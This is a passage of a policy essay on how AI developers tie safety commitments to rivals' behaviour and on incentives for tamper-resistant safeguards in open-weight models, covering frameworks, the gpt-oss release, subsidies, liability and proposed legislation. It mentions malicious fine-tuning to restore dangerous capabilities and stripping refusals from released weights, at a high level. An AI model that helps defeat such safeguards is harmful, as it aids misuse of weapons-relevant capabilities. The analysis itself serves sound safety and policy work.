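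When OpenAI announced a revised Preparedness Framework in 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, acknowledged the adjustment publicly, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

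Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the critics of the new framework. The third condition matters most here, and it may be weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second such model adds less to the overall risk, so the condition becomes easier to meet just when the clause applies.

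Google DeepMind made almost exactly the substitution argument in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did the same.

Anthropic made the largest change. It had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did, but in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if safety fell too far behind. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and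 the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

An appendix makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary. Both commitments cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If a single competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

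These commitments fit the substitution argument quite well. A leader's restraint can gain time, and other developers can adopt an affordable safeguard. But Anthropic's own models are closed, so it can strengthen their safeguards after release. An open-weight developer that copied the policy would have to decide before publishing the weights, and could not strengthen the safeguards on those weights later if it had misjudged its rivals.

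The policy also assumes that Anthropic's competitors will go ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that this has "not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies only after a rival releases something. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. If companies can drop commitments when competition intensifies, rivals have less reason to rely on those commitments, which makes the cooperation Anthropic wants harder to achieve.

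### Existing models as a reason to release

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models when deciding whether to release it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether a skilled attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Its safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach the threshold even after OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

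OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, then added Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the work. It says that because of these two models, gpt-oss-120b no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. OpenAI might have reached a different conclusion a few weeks earlier, even though the safety of gpt-oss itself would have been the same.

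The comparison probably understates the rivals' capabilities on long questions about biological threats, because OpenAI let its own models browse the web but tested the three Chinese models without browsing or malicious fine-tuning. With the same help, they might have matched gpt-oss more closely. But gpt-oss-120b scored highest on some of the biology tests, so "does not significantly advance" was a judgement about how large an improvement has to be to matter.

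The argument for comparing a release with rival models is that a developer should not sacrifice usefulness for no benefit. If a safeguard deprives a biologist of a useful assistant but takes nothing from a misuser, it has made the world slightly worse. It would be odd for the developer to ignore this just because it could feel that its own model was not to blame. To make the comparison, a developer must also check what its release would add to what is already available, which is more informative than listing everything the model can do.

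Each release becomes part of the baseline against which developers judge the next. When Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, gpt-oss was already one of those models. If every developer considers a 2-point gain on a test of dangerous biology too small to matter, ten releases could raise the best freely available score by 20 points without any developer considering its own advance significant. Even releases that add no capability can make misuse easier, by running on cheaper hardware or remaining available after another model disappears from hosting sites.

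Some comparisons are still useful despite this objection. If an equally capable and convenient model is already available without safeguards, withholding a second one prevents very little misuse, however the first came to be released. This reasoning is much weaker when the existing model is only nearly as good, or when the developer only expects a rival to release one soon. In both cases, the developer's release would give misusers something they don't yet have.

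The defence also depends on how large the sacrifice is. It is a good reason not to adopt TAR, which makes the model much less capable for every user, but a poor reason to skip a narrow filter on dangerous biology if the results in *Deep Ignorance* hold for larger models. Preventing even a small share of misuse could justify the small sacrifice that filter would require. Developers must decide on a filter before the main training run, when they cannot know which rival models will exist at release. A developer that left out the filter because it expected to be in the middle of the field might finish with the most capable open model and no time to retrain it.

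## What could make costly safeguards worth adopting

A developer that is alone in adopting a costly safeguard benefits only if the gains outweigh the loss of users. A government can change this by paying for the safeguard or requiring it of every developer. Courts and hosting companies can make it riskier to release a model without the safeguard, rivals can promise to adopt it too, and researchers can make it cheaper.

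All of these remedies have two limits. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so American money and courts have little influence over them. People also already have copies of capable models such as GLM-5.3, so a new safeguard can withhold only capabilities that existing models lack. None of the main American proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026, although the latest firm reports on the most important bills date from September.

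### Paying for safeguards

In an advance market commitment, a government promises to pay for something before anyone has made it. Donors have used one to get drug companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes one for open-weight models. The US government would set performance and safety criteria, then pay American developers a fixed sum only when they delivered models that met them. It would take no stake in the companies. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. The promise could also help developers raise private money, which some find hard because they give their models away.

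In the toy market with three equal developers, a developer that adopted the safeguard alone lost 2.2 points of market share with the small tax and 17.8 with the large one. If each point were worth $100 million a year, the developer would need about $220 million a year to offset the first loss and $1.8 billion a year to offset the second. Hedlin's budget might cover either, but most of it would presumably go to building strong American models in the first place.

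Much depends on how the government defines safety. If a model could qualify by refusing harmful requests, developers would train it to refuse, and anyone with the weights could remove the refusals. To reward tamper resistance, the government would have to let outside teams attack the weights before release, when the developer can still fix what they find. A demanding performance criterion might also exclude the hardened models the scheme was meant to encourage. The worst outcome would be a safeguard that passed the tests and failed a month after release, because the government would then have paid for a stronger model that people could keep and misuse.

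Hedlin also wants government agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models to closed ones where they need to customize a model or run it themselves. In the toy market, a lone adopter broke even if buyers who insisted on a hardened model made up about 3% of the market with the small tax, or 21% with the large one. Government purchasing could plausibly account for 3% of the market, but hardly 21%. Preferring open models to closed ones would not be enough, because an ordinary open-weight model would qualify. Agencies would have to ask for tamper resistance specifically, and those that wanted to fine-tune their models might not want it.

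The closest thing to a running programme is the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched in August to produce open-weight models for scientists. The department invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute models, data and fine-tuning work. Its announcement included no offer of payment or requirement for tamper resistance. Its first partner is the start-up Arcee, which has secured the computing power and will do the training, according to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). A biology filter would also fit poorly with Genesis, because the department wants models that scientists can adapt to subjects including biology.

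Subsidies for American developers give Alibaba and Z.ai no reason to change their own models. Hedlin replies that Chinese models will spread further if America doesn't compete with them, and that American releases could bring better safeguards to the rest of the world. This is a reasonable argument about ordinary users and casual misusers, but a determined misuser would still download a Chinese model unless the subsidized one was clearly better. A subsidy that produced one leading open-weight model would therefore improve safety more than a subsidy that produced several mid-ranking ones.

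Congress may also try to influence users' choice of models directly. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. This would help American developers whether or not they adopted safeguards.

### Making it riskier to go without

Someone harmed by a cyberattack might sue the developer whose model the attacker used, and argue that it was negligent to release the model without a tamper-resistant safeguard. American judges sometimes approach such questions with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

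B < P · L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. The formula assumes that the precaution would have prevented the harm. A lone safeguard prevents only a fraction 1 − *s* · *q* of it, where *s* is the share of misusers who switch to an unprotected rival and *q* is their relative chance of success there, so the condition becomes

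B < (1 − *s* · *q*) · P · L.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to $5 billion of damage, an expected loss of $50 million. If a $10 million filter would make 80% of misusers switch to a model with which they succeed 70% as often, and the rest give up, it would prevent $22 million of that loss, and a developer that skipped it would look negligent. If all of them would switch to an equally good model, the filter would prevent no loss and skipping it looks reasonable. Liability would then be weakest where rival models are closest in quality, which is also where a developer has the most to lose by adopting a safeguard alone. A court might reject the defence that misusers would have switched to another model, since every developer could use it and no victim would recover anything.

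Developers could also defend themselves by pointing out that nobody else hardens their models. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but they still give some weight to common practice. The first developer to adopt a safeguard without losing many users would weaken this defense for the others.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages. Even if it passed, victims would struggle to collect from a Chinese company without American assets. They might have more success against American companies that host or adapt its models. Liability could also persuade a developer to stop publishing weights, which may be cheaper than making them hard to tamper with.

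The safe harbour proposed in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would shield companies from antitrust law, not from lawsuits over misuse. Leading American laboratories want that protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The proposal would give it only to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

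The plan would reward tamper resistance only if the evaluators attacked the weights. If they did, a laboratory that wanted the exemption from American antitrust law would have a strong reason to find a safeguard that withstood the attacks. But the plan would also put more capable open-weight models on the market, and a model that passed by mistake could not be withdrawn after release. Chinese developers have little use for the exemption, so the plan would affect them only through stronger competition.

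Hosting companies have more influence over Chinese developers than American courts do. Amazon and Microsoft can host Chinese models for their customers, and many people outside China download weights from Hugging Face. If these companies refused new models that failed a tampering test, Alibaba would lose part of its foreign audience unless its models passed. Someone determined to misuse a model could still find the files on ModelScope or a file-sharing network, so the pressure on developers would be mainly commercial.

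Probably no major host requires tamper resistance now, since Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistance training for leading models on Hugging Face. NVIDIA has acquired Hugging Face, according to the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, and may not be eager to introduce such a requirement. It sells more chips when more people run open models. It also publishes its own models, so its rivals would probably distrust any safety condition it set. A host that acted alone would face the same problem as developers, because uploaders could go to a more permissive site.

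### One rule for everyone

A rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of going first, provided that users have nowhere else to go.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a rule in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He cites AE Studio and Anthropic's work on removable modules as one promising way to do so.

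Such tests would not necessarily make tamper resistance worth adopting. A model could pass with ordinary refusals if testers only asked it for help with a weapon. If they also fine-tuned it as a misuser would, a highly capable open-weight model could pass only if the dangerous ability was missing or very hard to restore. Release would then depend on tamper resistance, and being able to release the model is worth far more to the developer than a few points of market share.

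President Trump signed an order in June 2026 requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework is so far voluntary and covers only closed models, according to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering including open models. A voluntary framework would still depend on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China "doesn't care about," according to a source quoted in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026).

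The exemption may not help open-weight developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes two opposing predictions. Companies trying to catch up may benefit from fewer obstacles, or customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. In the second case, an open-weight developer might want a test it could pass.

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definitions do not exempt open-weight models, and they list releasing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. The duties increase with company size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

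| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a covered model | Publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks; report serious incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with an independent audit every year |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also have a licensed outside organisation judge whether protections are adequate |

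A company has to pass both thresholds to enter a higher tier. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training and gave its models away might have too little revenue to need an audit. The top tier could include Alibaba but would probably leave out Moonshot and Z.ai. The bill covers foreign companies that make models available in American commerce, but its fines would be hard to collect from a company with no business in the United States.

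The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could shut down a hosted model, but it would help with an open-weight model only if it came before release.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk affects whether a developer could justify a release by pointing to rivals. The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answers. However, the main definition covers only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and the bill's definitions don't settle whether a rival's free model makes assistance publicly available. If it does, each release without safeguards could make the next one easier to justify.

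LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and still before House committees in September. Senators were meanwhile drafting their own bill, which would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block some releases, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI also asked Congress in September for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

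The European Union's binding AI Act already includes obligations around safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). Neither is a duty to make a model hard to tamper with.

A rule that didn't cover China would put American developers in the position of lone adopters. Suppose two of the three developers in the toy market are American and only they must adopt the safeguard. With the large tax, each American developer falls from 33.3% of the market to 21.2%, and the Chinese developer rises to 57.6%. With the small tax, each American developer keeps 32.2%. An American law that effectively required TAR could seriously harm American developers, while one that required a narrow biology filter would probably do them little harm. Under either law, a misuser could still choose the Chinese model.

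Amodei accepts that testing has to include China and thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too. Hedlin adds that such a deal would be easier if both countries had leading open-weight models, because an American proposal that restricted only Chinese models would look like an attack on China's industry. Biology is also where filtering seems to do the least damage to general capability, so both sides would give up relatively little in an agreement limited to it.

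Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips and crack down on Chinese companies that copy American models on an industrial scale by training on those models' answers. If these measures slowed Chinese developers down, an American open-weight developer could have a longer lead, and its safeguard would keep new abilities from misusers for longer. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect an American developer's sales without reducing misuse because, as Amodei points out, the people who would misuse these models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

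### The case against compulsory rules

Much of the industry opposes restrictions on open models. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face were among the first to sign *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on NVIDIA's site. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price and led officials to consider action against Chinese models.

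The signatories concede that developers lose control of their weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that outsiders can find flaws and develop safeguards only if they can examine the weights. They also think that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that "premature restrictions" could drive innovation overseas.

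Amodei agrees that open models widen access and give customers more control, but doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing a defence could take years. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its systems, which supports the letter's argument about cybersecurity. But Amodei has a good case on virology, because it is harder to see how a public model's knowledge of dangerous viruses would protect people as quickly as it could harm them.

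The letter's signatories also object to restrictions, not to safeguards. They ask the government to give researchers computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. The government could spend some of that money on tamper resistance without contradicting the letter.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to compulsory testing itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks compares a testing agency to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks expects long waits for approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. In a market where Moonshot planned to publish a major model six weeks after Z.ai's, a three-month wait could hurt a developer more than the safeguard would.

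Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only large companies can easily follow. The suspicion has some basis, since Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors and has supported exemptions based on revenue, training costs or capability. The House bill has such exemptions. If an audit cost $10 million, that would be at most 1% of the three-year AI spending of any company required to have one.

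Exemptions for small companies don't remove the difference between open and closed developers of the same size. An open-weight developer cannot correct a weakness after release, so it would probably need more testing to meet the same rule, and it usually earns less from each user to pay for that testing. Kahn thinks the public is better off with safety rules even if large companies find them easier to follow, and compares AI developers to San Francisco's 3,000 restaurants, which still compete under food regulations. His point is fair for regulation in general, but AI developers, unlike restaurants, compete with free products from other countries.

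Alex Gladstein, writing in the Journal of Democracy, is concerned about political dissidents, who can run an open-weight model privately, whereas a closed model's owner could give their questions to a government. A rule that led developers to stop publishing weights would harm dissidents, but one that led developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models would not, because organizing a protest doesn't require virology.

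### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer could announce that it will adopt a safeguard once certain rivals do. The developer loses nothing if they refuse, and the rivals know that it would soon follow if they went first.

In the toy market's prisoner's dilemma, with the large tax and a 10-point gain from having the safeguard, all three developers do better if everyone adopts it, so they should all want to sign such a promise. If only the two American developers sign, each ends up with 31.2 points, down from 33.3, so the promise needs the Chinese developer too. With the small tax, the two Americans would lose only 1.1 points each by adopting together, so they could go ahead without the Chinese developer.

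A developer can sign a joint promise to adopt safeguards and then break it. If two of three signatories publish hardened models and the third then releases an ordinary one, the third gains users that its rivals cannot quickly win back. A workable promise would therefore name the rivals, the test and the releases it covers, and perhaps require an outside group to check all the models before anyone publishes.

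OpenAI's Charter shows how easily promises that depend on what rivals do can become vague. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the company committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. No rival can be sure when it would meet that description. Newer policies have more specific clauses about competitors, but no open-weight developer seems to have promised to adopt tamper resistance once named rivals do.

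Companies may also fear antitrust law, since rivals who agree to limit their products can look like a cartel. Lawfare argues that even the possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies, and suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for cooperation on safety or copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Either change would take little effort, but it would only permit American companies to cooperate. They would still need a reason to do so, and for an expensive safeguard they would also need Chinese companies to join them.

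### Cheaper methods for everyone

Sharing better methods requires the least government action. If researchers reduced the large tax in the toy market to the small one, a developer that expected to gain only 3 points from a better reputation or a few cautious customers would adopt the safeguards. Its rivals would too if they expected the same gain.

Chinese developers can use a published method without American money, permission or trust. Hedlin compares sharing such methods to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. This sharing has already begun on a small scale, since the filtering results in *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's work with AE Studio are public. Unlike a subsidy, a shared method does not give one developer an advantage over the others, so a company that invents one may prefer to keep it secret. It would gain little by doing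 so, however, because few customers currently pay for tamper resistance.

Hedlin also proposes that closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. This could make up for some of the capability that a safeguard removes. The seller could make the safeguard a condition of the sale. It could also leave dangerous subjects out of the answers, since distillation could otherwise restore the knowledge that a filter had removed.

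Developers need a reason to adopt even a free safeguard. Alibaba would have to build a filter, test it and accept complaints from biologists, and it might see no benefit. Low-cost methods therefore work best with a modest incentive, such as a purchasing requirement or a host's tampering test, which can be much weaker than the incentive a costly safeguard would need. Timing matters more than with the other remedies, because each capable model released before the method is ready stays available without it.
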